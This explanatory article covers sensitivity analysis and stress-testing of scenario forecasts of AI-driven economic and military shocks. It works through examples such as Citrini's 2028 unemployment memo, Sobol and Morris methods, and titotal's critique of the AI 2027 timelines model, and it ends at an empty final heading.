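# Sensitivity analysis and stress-testing of scenario forecasts of AI-enabled military or economic shocks

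## What it means to test a scenario forecast

Sensitivity analysis and stress-testing are ways of checking whether a conclusion about the future still holds when its assumptions change. Forecasters apply them to scenarios in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to start a war, puts many people out of work or triggers a financial crash. No such event has yet happened on the scale these scenarios describe, so forecasters cannot compare the scenarios with past cases, but they can still work out how much a scenario depends on each assumption.

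A scenario is a path of events that follows from stated assumptions. Many scenarios have no probability attached, including the five that the British Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). A forecast states how likely an outcome is, or how large a quantity will be. An example, with invented figures, is "There is a 10% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% in June 2028." A conditional forecast supposes that some other event happens. For example, if AI can do most office work by the end of 2027, the chance of unemployment that high is 25%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, explain that conditional forecasts are more useful to governments because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether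 a given course of action would change that chance.

People often draw a forecast from a scenario, and the result inherits every assumption in the story.

### An economic shock and a military shock

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the saved wages on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. By the memo's date, US unemployment stands at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%, according to the summary in Fortune by Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Well-paid borrowers who lost their jobs default on their mortgages. Software companies also default, because their clients now use AI to write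 the programs they used to rent.

OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the essay's preface, which calls the essay "a scenario, not a prediction". But Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's market dip. If it did, it is an example of reflexivity, in which a forecast influences the events it describes.

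The Government Office for Science describes a similar scenario, "Transformation Economy", in which AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. British unemployment rises to recession levels and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Weak consumer spending then cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

One kind of military shock that worries researchers is AI speeding up escalation. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, defines nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict growing past a threshold that at least one side regards as critical and ending in the use of nuclear weapons. A state may escalate intentionally, or inadvertently if it did not foresee where its actions would lead, probably because they crossed a rival's threshold.

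AI matters here mainly because of its speed. The Next Web's *AI eclipsed nuclear weapons as the dominant threat*, which covers an Asian defence summit, notes that deterrence assumes leaders have time to assess information and consult allies before they act. AI systems can identify targets and recommend responses faster than humans can oversee them. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) also points to a higher likelihood of false alarms in early-warning systems. The danger extends beyond weapons that fire by themselves. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways are concerned about software that only recommends targets or ranks courses of action, because commanders under time pressure can hardly verify its recommendations.

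A scenario made from these parts might begin with a border clash between two nuclear-armed states. One side's software misreads a troop rotation as preparation for an attack and recommends an immediate strike on a missile battery. The commander has four minutes to decide and approves the strike. The battery also protects the rival's nuclear launchers, so the rival's leaders interpret the strike as the start of an attempt to disarm them and prepare to use their nuclear weapons first.

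### Assumptions, causal story and conclusion

Both stories have the same logical form. Call the conclusion Y and the assumptions x₁ to xₙ:

Y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The letter f stands for the causal story that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion. In an economic model, f is a set of equations. In an essay or a wargame, it is the writers' or players' judgment about what follows from what.

A toy version of the office-worker shock shows how this works:

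U = b + s × a × (1 − r)

U is the unemployment rate in 2028, and b is the starting rate, here 4.3%, about the US figure in early 2026. The other values are invented. Suppose AI can do the jobs of 40% of the workforce (s), employers hand over 30% of those jobs to AI (a), and 50% of the displaced workers find other work (r). Then 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so unemployment rises by six percentage points to 10.3%. The inputs were chosen to make this result close to Citrini's number.

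Such a calculation can go wrong because a parameter, a number fed into the model, has the wrong value. Much of the rebuttal of the essay by Citadel Securities (2026), a trading firm, concerns the parameter a. The firm noted that new technologies have historically spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again. It also cited survey data in which daily use of AI at work looked stable, and an 11% rise over the year in job postings for software engineers. Those figures describe the start of 2026, so they are weak evidence about 2028 if adoption was still on the early, flat part of the curve.

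A structural assumption is a choice about which causes a model includes and how they connect, and it can be wrong even when every number is right. The toy formula has no link between displaced workers' spending and other people's jobs. In Citrini's story, that link destroys more jobs because people without wages stop buying. In Citadel's, demand holds up because cheaper production lowers prices and raises purchasing power, while owners spend or reinvest their profits. If every ten job losses caused two more, the six-point rise in unemployment would become 7.2 points and the rate would reach 11.5%. If cheaper goods instead created two jobs for every ten lost, the rate would be 9.1%.

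Historical precedents do not show which link is right. Citadel cites steam power and electrification, which raised real incomes. Lichtenberg reports a reply based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew but wages stagnated.

The third danger is that the model leaves something out. Citadel's example is the price of compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Rapid automation would raise demand for compute and therefore its price, and once compute costs more than human labour for a given task, employers stop replacing people at that task. The toy formula omits this effect, so running it with different values of s, a and r would never reveal that the price of compute matters. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), an article on risk analysis, similarly places uncertainty about events, parameters and models inside the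 modelling exercise, and places outside it both the inadequacies that analysts acknowledge and those they do not know about.

### What a test can ask

Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions affect a scenario's conclusion most by measuring how much the conclusion changes when they change. In the toy formula, suppose that experts place s between 35% and 45% but can narrow a only to between 5% and 60%. Varying s moves unemployment between about 9.5% and 11%, while varying a moves it between 5.3% and 16.3%. Better evidence about adoption would therefore be far more useful than better evidence about which jobs AI can do. *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online textbook, calls this use of the method factor prioritization.

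Changing one assumption at a time can mislead. Halving a lowers unemployment in 2028 by three points, to 7.3%. Raising r from 50% to 75% also lowers it by three points. Making both changes lowers it by 4.5 points, not six. The 1.5-point difference is an interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when two or more assumptions change together. Analysts often miss interactions because most published work changes one factor at a time, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, a page from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. One remedy is to use Sobol indices, which divide the spread in a model's results among its inputs and their interactions.

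The British scenarios allow a rough check of this kind without equations. Two of the five, "Transformation Economy" and "Augmented Growth", give AI capability the same score, 3 out of 5. Unemployment reaches recession levels in one and stays stable in the other, mostly because of differences in whether AI replaces workers or assists them and how far people let it act alone. The comparison shows only what the scenario writers believe about causes, without measuring them, but it is a reason not to read a forecast of AI capability as a forecast of unemployment.

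Analysts can also use counterfactual analysis to find what change would reverse the conclusion. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened, or would happen, if one condition were different. Where there is a formula, the analyst can solve for the threshold at which the conclusion flips. The conclusion "unemployment will exceed 10%" fails once a drops below 28.5%, just under the assumed 30%, while the weaker conclusion "unemployment will exceed 7%" holds until a falls below 13.5%. The border clash has no formula, but an analyst can still ask whether the strike would have happened if the commander had had four hours, or if the rules had required a second sensor to confirm the threat. If the answer is no, the outcome depends on the short decision time or the lack of confirmation, and governments can act on both.

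The last question is which plans survive if the expected future does not arrive. A stress test applies a severe but plausible shock to a system, plan or policy to see whether it holds. The tester need not think the shock is likely. A finance ministry might assume the "Transformation Economy", in which income-tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises, and check whether its budget rules still work. A defence ministry might assume a false alarm and check whether its leaders could contact the other side in time. Robust decision making extends this approach by testing policies against many simulated futures.

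### Why detailed stories seem likely

A scenario needs detail to be useful in planning. Detail also makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added event can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged. For example, the probability that AI displaces office workers and the mortgage market fails cannot exceed the probability that AI displaces office workers.

Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, and professionals commit it too. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the break together with the invasion.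 The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

Citadel argues that a lasting collapse in demand would need five things: a marked acceleration in adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no response from government budgets, very little new investment to absorb the profits, and compute that expands without limit. If each has an 80% chance, which is generous, and they are independent of one another, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the full scenario is unlikely even though each condition is likely.

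Steps in a causal story are seldom independent, so the correct rule multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If the first of five steps has an 80% chance and its success lifts each later one to 95%, the total is 65%. Cheaper and better AI might raise the chances of both adoption and replacement in this way. Dependence can also lower the total. Citadel expects democracies that face mass displacement to respond with spending and regulation, so "no response from government budgets" becomes less likely if the earlier steps happen. If the chance of that step falls to 30% and the other four stay at 80%, the total is 12%. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance overall and nothing is known about how they depend on one another, the probability that all five happen could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

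Multiplying probabilities can also make a critic overconfident. A critic can lower the estimated probability of any scenario by splitting it into more steps, or by making the steps more demanding than the outcome requires. For example, unemployment of 10.2% means about six more people in every hundred out of work, which is far less than near-total replacement of labour. An outcome can also be likelier than any single path to it. If three mutually exclusive paths lead to mass unemployment and each has a 10% chance, the chance of mass unemployment by one of them is 30%.

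### Deep uncertainty

Testing a scenario forecast is more than a technical matter because experts disagree on f and on the probabilities. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* gives the usual definition of this problem: experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to assign to its key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes.

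AI shocks meet each part of that definition. Citrini and Citadel disagree about how the economy works. On probabilities, Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models built on computing trends put human-level AI in the 2030s, while the median estimate in the latest large expert survey was 2047 and some leaders of AI companies expected it within four years. Different definitions of human-level AI explain part of the gap, but people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, also reach very different conclusions. Values can differ too. A government may gladly accept some job losses in return for faster growth, while the people who lose their jobs may not.

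A single best guess is a poor guide in such conditions, because a plan tuned to it may fail badly if the guess is wrong. For example, if a government sizes an unemployment fund for a 5% unemployment rate, the fund is the cheapest choice at that rate but runs out of money at 10%. A fund that expands automatically when unemployment rises costs a little more at 5% but can still pay benefits at 10%. The second fund is a robust policy, meaning that it does acceptably well across many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice built on predictions can also undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

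Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts of advanced AI as defence ministries treat a possible war over Taiwan. Military planners prepare for such a contingency because it is plausible and its consequences are grave, without waiting for agreement on its probability. The comparison is good up to a point, but governments with limited budgets cannot prepare for every plausible scenario. They have to rank scenarios, which requires rough judgements of likelihood. Sarma and colleagues accept that some inputs to forecasts, such as trends in computing power and investment, carry predictive information.

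## Mathematical ways to find the assumptions that matter

Suppose that the share of work AI affects in 2030, Y, equals m × d. Capability, m, is the share of work that AI could affect, and adoption, d, is the share of that work for which people actually use it. Each has a low and a high value: 0.2 or 0.5 for m, and 0.2 or 0.6 for d. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use these values in the mildest and the most extreme of their three scenarios, without attaching probabilities to them. For the sake of the example, let the low and high values be equally likely, and let m and d be independent, so that learning one gives no information about the other. Y then has four possible values:

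| | d = 0.2 | d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| m = 0.2 | 4% | 12% |
| m = 0.5 | 10% | 30% |

Ten assumptions with five possible values each have almost ten million combinations. That is too many to check by hand, so analysts need ways to choose which ones to try and to summarise the results.

### One assumption at a time

The simplest method starts with every assumption at a central value. The analyst moves one assumption to its lowest and then its highest value, records the result each time, and returns it to its central value before moving to the next. In the example, the central values are m = 0.35 and d = 0.4, which give Y = 14%. Y ranges from 8% to 20% as m varies, and from 7% to 21% as d varies. The analyst then draws a horizontal bar for each assumption's range, with the longest at the top. Analysts call the chart a tornado diagram because it narrows towards the bottom. Here d has the longer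 bar, at 14 percentage points compared with 12 for m.

The chart is easy to read because any change in the result must come from the one assumption that changed. But its bars run only from 7% to 21%, while the true outcomes run from 4% to 30%, because reaching either extreme requires changing both assumptions.

The effect of changing an assumption also depends on the starting point. From the low corner of the table, where Y is 4%, raising m alone adds 6 points and raising d alone adds 8, but raising both adds 26. The 12 points beyond the sum of the separate effects are the interaction. From the high corner, lowering m alone removes 18 points, three times what raising m alone added at the low corner.

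When analysts vary one assumption at a time, the share of possible combinations they miss grows quickly with the number of assumptions. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, picture the combinations as a cube with one dimension per input and the central values in the middle. Moving one input at a time reaches the centres of the faces but never the corners, so every tested point lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs but only 0.25% of it with ten. Most scenarios of AI-driven shocks lie in the corners, where several assumptions take extreme values at once.

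### Solving for a threshold value

A finance ministry may not need to know Y exactly. Suppose its retraining budget runs out if AI affects more than 15% of work. Setting m × d = 0.15 and solving for adoption gives the threshold:

d* = 0.15 / m

The budget fails once adoption passes 30% if m is 0.5, or about 43% if m is 0.35. If m is 0.2, the threshold is 75%, which is above the highest value of d in the example, so the budget holds at every adoption level considered. A single threshold, such as "the plan fails if adoption exceeds 30%", is therefore correct for only one value of m.

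This method needs no probabilities. Two officials who disagree about how fast companies will adopt AI can still agree that 30% is the figure to watch if AI turns out to be very capable. With more inputs, the boundary between success and failure rarely has a simple formula, so analysts search for it in thousands of simulated futures, a technique called scenario discovery.

### Morris screening

When a model has dozens of inputs and takes hours to run, the Morris method identifies which inputs matter in relatively few runs. It still changes one input at a time, but from many starting points.

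The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and picks a random starting combination. Then the analyst moves each input in turn by a fixed step, Δ, and runs the model after every move. Each move gives an elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₙ) − f(x₁, …, xₙ)] / Δ

Repeating the procedure several times from other random starting points gives each input a set of elementary effects. The average of their absolute sizes, μ*, measures how strongly the input affects the result. Their standard deviation, σ, measures how much that effect varies across starting points.

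In the example, each input has only two values, so one step covers the whole range. The effect of m is 6 points when adoption is low and 18 when it is high, which gives μ* = 12 and σ = 6. The effect of d is 8 or 20 points, so μ* = 14 and σ = 6. If m and d were added instead of multiplied, σ would be zero for both. A large σ can mean either an interaction or a curved relationship. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) point out in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* that the method cannot distinguish the two. Because m × d is linear in each input, all the spread here comes from the interaction.

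With n inputs and r repeats, the method takes r × (n + 1) runs. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, applied it to a simple model of a river flooding over a dyke. With eight inputs and five repeats, 45 runs were enough to show that three of the inputs, including the river's width, had no influence. They fixed those three and studied the other five more closely. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes this use of the method as a frequent first step before an analysis that takes more computation.

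The flood model also shows how a method that takes little computation can mislead. When Iooss and Lemaître fitted a straight-line regression to 100 runs, the height of the dyke explained none of the variation in total cost, although the Morris method had placed it among the strongest influences. A higher dyke prevents floods but costs more to build, and these two effects probably cancelled out in the straight-line fit.

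### Dividing up the variance

The Sobol method measures the spread in a model's results by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the example, the mean of Y is 0.14. Three of the four outcomes are below the mean, by 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, and the fourth is 0.16 above it. The average of the squared distances is 0.0094, which is the variance of Y.

The first-order index of an input is the share of the variance that it explains by itself:

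Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | xᵢ] is the average of Y when xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. Y averages 0.08 when m is 0.2 and 0.20 when m is 0.5. The variance of those two averages is 0.0036, which is 38% of Y's total variance of 0.0094. For d, the averages are 0.07 and 0.21, and their variance is 0.0049, or 52% of the total. The remaining 0.0009, about 10%, comes from the interaction between m and d.

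These shares come from splitting the formula itself into parts. Every outcome in the table equals

Y = 0.14 ± 0.06 ± 0.07 ± 0.03

The first sign is plus when m is high, the second when d is high, and the third when m and d are both high or both low. Squaring 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03 gives the three pieces of the variance.

The total index adds to an input's own share every interaction in which it takes part:

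S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | x₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here x₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except xᵢ. The index is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every other input. If the analyst knows that d is 0.2, Y can still be 0.04 or 0.10, a variance of 0.0009. If d is 0.6, Y can be 0.12 or 0.30, a variance of 0.0081. The average of these variances, 0.0045, is 48% of the total variance of Y, so the total index of m is 48%. The total index of d is 62%. The two indices add up to 110% because each includes the interaction between m and d.

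A research funder would use the first-order index, which shows that learning the true value of d would remove 52% of the variance on average. A modeller who wants to simplify the model would use the total index instead and fix any input whose total index is close to zero.

The interaction's Sobol share is only 10%, but it accounts for 12 of the 26 points between the low corner and the high one. The figures differ because the Sobol method averages the effect of m over low and high adoption, so m's own share already includes part of the two inputs' joint effect. The 10% therefore doesn't mean that someone planning for the 30% case can study capability and adoption separately.

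The main drawback is the number of model runs needed, which Iooss and Lemaître put at up to 10,000 for each input to estimate an index with an uncertainty of 10%. Many analysts therefore build an emulator, a fast statistical imitation of the model, and analyse that. When Francom and Nachtsheim tried this on a ten-input model of metal strength, an emulator built from 1,000 runs gave the same indices as two million runs of the model itself. One input explained about 70% of the variance by itself. The Morris method had identified the same three leading inputs after 44 runs. A wargame with human players can hardly be repeated even 44 times, so these methods suit computer models far better than games or written scenarios.

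### How the analyst's choices change the answer

The shares of 38%, 52% and 10% are not fixed properties of capability and adoption. They depend on the range given to each input and on the outcome the analyst studies:

| Version of the example | m alone | d alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 38% | 52% | 10% |
| d is 0.3 or 0.5 | 71% | 24% | 4% |
| Outcome is the logarithm of Y | 41% | 59% | 0% |
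| Outcome is whether Y exceeds 25% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In the second row, adoption has the same average but half the range, and capability becomes by far the more important assumption. The ranking changed only because the analyst claimed to know more about adoption, so a ranking of assumptions is no more reliable than the evidence for the ranges.

The third row uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the interaction disappears. An analyst might prefer logarithms when proportional changes matter more than absolute ones. The last row is closest to a forecast of a shock, because a shock either happens or does not. Y exceeds 25% only when both inputs are high, so the interaction is as important as either input.

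The ranking of inputs can also depend on the sensitivity measure. Francom and Nachtsheim compared Sobol indices on the metal-strength model with the delta index, which measures how much fixing an input shifts the whole distribution of results, not just its variance. The second and third most important inputs swapped places.

### When assumptions move together

So far we have treated m and d as independent. The steps of a causal story rarely are, and Korinek and colleagues raise both values together from one scenario to the next.

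In the extreme case, m and d are perfectly correlated, so both are low or both are high. Y is then 4% or 30%, with equal chances. The average rises from 14% to 17%, and the variance rises from 0.0094 to 0.0169, although the possible values of each input are the same. The chance of the 30% outcome doubles from one in four to one in two.

The Sobol indices can no longer be read as shares of the variance in Y. Anyone who knows either m or d also knows the other, and therefore Y, so each has a first-order index of 100%. Both total indices are zero, because once the analyst knows one input, the other adds no uncertainty. An analyst who looked only at the total indices might conclude that neither assumption mattered.

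One remedy is to use Shapley effects, named after a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley effect is a weighted average of the extra variance it explains when added to each possible group of other inputs. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) shows that these effects are never negative and always sum to 100%, even when inputs are correlated. In the example, m and d get 50% each. This divides the variance fairly but is not evidence about causes. If a government restricted the use of AI, adoption could fall while capability stayed high, and the 50% figure would not show how much the restriction changed Y. That change can be calculated from the original formula, in which cutting d from 0.6 to 0.2 while m stays at 0.5 reduces Y from 30% to 10%.

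Regulation of the kind Citadel expects could make the correlation negative. If high capability always came with low adoption, Y would be either 10% or 12%, which removes almost all the uncertainty. The same four input values can describe a near-certain, moderate outcome or an even chance of an extreme one, depending only on how m and d move together. Forecasters who give a careful range for each assumption but ignore the links between them leave out much of what determines the forecast.

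### Scores that fall while rankings hold

Whether a result counts as sensitive also depends on the conclusion being drawn from it. For example, *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (Kancs, 2026) scored 28 European NATO members on their capacity to replace equipment, refill stocks and keep forces supplied in a long crisis. The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the wider economy, supply chains, the defence industry and logistics.

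Kancs then applied five kinds of stress, including broken supply chains, a rush to replace equipment sent to a war elsewhere, and reduced help from allies. None of them is an AI shock, so the results are useful here as an example of method, not as an estimate of how AI would affect European defence.

When several stresses occurred together, the average score fell from 0.610 to 0.491, a loss of 19.5%, but the order of the countries barely changed. No country moved more than two places in the central version of that test, or more than three in the most severe, and Germany and France stayed first and second in every scenario. A claim that Germany is better prepared than Latvia therefore holds up under combined stresses, but a claim that Europe could keep its forces supplied through a long crisis might not.

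Part of this stability comes from the design. Every country receives the same shocks, whereas in a real crisis one country might lose its ports while its neighbour lost nothing. The score for the wider economy, a quarter of the total, also stays fixed. The four components have equal weights in every scenario, so the stress tests do not show whether different weights would change the ranking.

The order of the losses is much less stable than the order of the scores. France loses most when countries must replace equipment sent abroad, and Iceland loses most when supply chains break.

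The study also used two methods to find the most important cause of the combined loss, and they gave different results. Varying each parameter between its low and high settings ranked the availability of imports first. Switching off each source of stress completely ranked the demand for replacement equipment first. The first method is better for finding where more research would narrow the estimate, and the second is better for finding which problem would be most worth removing.

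### Selective and token testing

An analyst can use any of these methods and still mislead readers by choosing what to vary. Suppose someone fixes m at 0.5, varies d between 0.4 and 0.6, and reports that AI will affect at least a fifth of all work "in every case tested". That is true, but if m is 0.2, AI will affect less than a fifth of all work for every value of d in the original example.

Economists have argued about this problem for decades. In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) wrote that econometricians, who estimate economic relationships from data, liked to present themselves as experimenters comparing plots of farmland, an image he called grossly misleading. Conversable Economist (2024) summarizes his warning that a researcher who divides a dataset in enough ways and tries enough statistical methods on each piece can almost always find a result that confirms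 what they already believed.

Leamer's remedy was to search for weak points systematically. In BITSS's *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?*, he describes designing tools that show how much conclusions change when the starting assumptions are adjusted slightly or replaced with whole sets of alternatives. By his standard, a conclusion is sturdy only if a believably wide set of assumptions leads to a usefully narrow set of answers. The m × d example does badly on that standard because its ranges are believable, but the result, "between 4% and 30% of work", is too wide to settle the size of a retraining budget.

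His best-known tool, extreme bounds analysis, estimates a relationship with many combinations of other variables and reports the highest and lowest results. The reply *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?* argued that the method is as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. *The sensitivity of sensitivity analysis* later used simulated data to compare several definitions of a robust result. The choice of definition strongly affected which results passed, and no definition reliably avoided both false alarms and missed effects. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science*, keep the exhaustive search but extend it to several kinds of modelling choice at once, because most analyses vary only a few.

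Angrist and Pischke (2010) doubt that sensitivity analysis was the main reason empirical economics improved. They credit most of the improvement to better research designs, especially real and natural experiments. Forecasters of AI shocks can use such designs for only part of the causal chain. An experiment can measure what happens to jobs at companies that adopt AI early, but nobody can run one on an economy-wide collapse that has not happened. Forecasters still have to vary their assumptions about the rest of the chain.

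Saltelli and colleagues are more concerned about token analysis, in which a modeller changes a few inputs one at a time and declares the model tested. Some modellers lack training in better methods, and some do not want to stray far from a baseline they trust. Others may want to hide how uncertain their forecast is. An honest test may show that both large gains and large losses are possible, which a client who paid for a forecast may not want to hear, so a modeller can narrow the inputs until the range of results looks acceptable.

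They recommend varying all the uncertain inputs together over their full ranges, reporting how uncertain the result is, and only then dividing that uncertainty among the inputs. For models that inform policy, they add sensitivity auditing, in which the analyst looks for ranges that someone has widened or narrowed to get a convenient answer. In the example, an auditor would ask what evidence justified narrowing the adoption range from 0.2–0.6 to 0.3–0.5. That change lowers the worst case from 30% to 25% and moves capability from second to first in the ranking of inputs.

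## Models of when powerful AI arrives

In the m × d example, capability was either 0.2 or 0.5, and which value suits 2030 depends on how fast AI improves. Most scenarios of economic and military shocks also rest on an assumption about the speed of AI progress. Citrini's memo requires AI agents that can replace software engineers before mid-2028, and the British "Transformation Economy" requires AI that can do most remote work from 2029. The border clash scenario depends less on timing, because software that recommends targets already exists.

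An error in the forecast arrival date of powerful AI carries over into every scenario that uses that date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very capable AI has a 50% chance of existing by 2029. If it exists, a financial crash and a military crisis each have a 20% chance, independently of each other, and if it doesn't, neither happens. Each shock then has a 10% chance overall. If the 50% should have been 10%, each shock's chance falls to 2%. Sharing a date also makes the shocks more likely to happen together. With the original 50%, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%, compared with 1% if the shocks were unrelated.

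The speed of progress matters as well as the date. The government response that Citadel expects would be harder to arrange if AI went from assisting office workers to replacing them in one year instead of ten.

Early models of AI's arrival started from computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used estimates of the human brain's computation to project when someone could afford to train an AI of similar ability. Tom Davidson's later model added the feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research. According to a summary quoted on Astral Codex Ten (2023), his model projected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

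### The AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The authors presented 2027 as a plausible year, but none of them gave it as their median forecast. They also published a model of the story's first step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

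The model uses a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines an AI's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. An AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a task that takes humans an hour in minutes. *AI 2027* used a stricter version that requires 80% success, and on that measure the best AI of early 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes.

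Each run of the simulation starts with a 15-minute horizon and lengthens it along a chosen curve until it reaches the level that a forecaster equates with a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic set that level at 1.5 months of human work and Eli Lifland at 10 years. The simulation adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, then shortens the whole period to account for AI speeding up the research. Many runs, with most parameters drawn at random from a range, give a spread of dates.

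The forecasters gave about 40% probability each to a curve with a constant doubling time and a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the same model, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

### How shrinking doublings add up

Let the first doubling take T months and each later one take a fraction r of the time of the last. The total time for n doublings is

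S = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying every term by r and subtracting the result from S cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves S − rS = T − Trⁿ. Therefore

S = T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is 1, the doublings never get shorter and the total is simply nT. With T = 4 months, the totals are:

| Number of doublings | r = 1 | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 32 months | 26 months |
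| 30 | 120 months | 63 months | 38 months |
| Infinitely many | never | 80 months | 40 months |

The last row follows because rⁿ shrinks towards zero when r is below 1, so the total approaches T / (1 − r). At r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite by then.

Jurkovic's threshold is tasks of 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's threshold uses tasks about 80 times as long and takes about 16 doublings to reach. Choosing Lifland's threshold over Jurkovic's adds 24 months to the forecast at r = 1, but less than seven months at r = 0.9.

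The starting point loses influence in the same way. Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, or about 36 doublings. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would add 12 years to the forecast at r = 1 but less than 14 months at r = 0.9.

### What the result depended on

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal checked the model's code and its written justification. According to the RAND review, influential models of AI progress mostly lack such independent testing.

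titotal reports that a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The full simulation gives earlier dates than the bare formula partly because it also draws short doubling times and includes the research speed-up. The late median shows that many runs did respond to the change, probably those without the superexponential curve. But a model in which an AI that can barely do anything most often becomes a superhuman coder within about a year and a half gets that date from its curve, with little help from the data.

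The authors could defend the curve as an approximation used only up to the threshold, and titotal accepts that a formula can be useful over a short period even if it breaks down later. But titotal objects that they had little reason to choose this curve. They argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less extra skill than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubts this because AI learns from examples, and far more tutorials exist for short tasks than for long ones. The authors also cited faster growth in 2024 and 2025, but a faster constant pace would explain that equally well.

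The simulations varied the doubling time but kept r at 0.9 in every superexponential run, so each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Changing that reduction to 5% moves the point of infinity from 40 months to 80, and raising it to 20% moves the point to 20 months. An input that never varies has a Sobol index of zero, so even a full variance analysis of those runs would not have shown that r is one of the model's most important parameters.

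The forecasters preferred a second method, which began with the date when AI would reach top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They fitted an S-curve to past scores, assumed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that other ceilings between 1.75 and 2.25 made little difference. The best human score was about 1.5, so AI would eventually pass it under every ceiling they tried, but never under a ceiling of 1.4. titotal also found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve. Lifland said the curve had informed those estimates.

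Another test is to run a model backwards. The equation for the research speed-up implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic estimated the help from AI at 3–30%.

To show how little the data could settle, titotal drew six curves that a modeller might defend, without endorsing any of them:

| Curve | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches 10 years |
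|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, Jurkovic's values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Slowly rising growth rate | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

METR's dataset then had only 11 points. The choice among these curves is a structural assumption, so varying the parameters of one curve would not show what the others predict. Early results also do little to distinguish them. If the first doubling takes four months (T = 4), the first four doublings take 16 months when the doubling time stays constant (r = 1) and about 14 months when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9).

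### The reply, and acting on a flawed model

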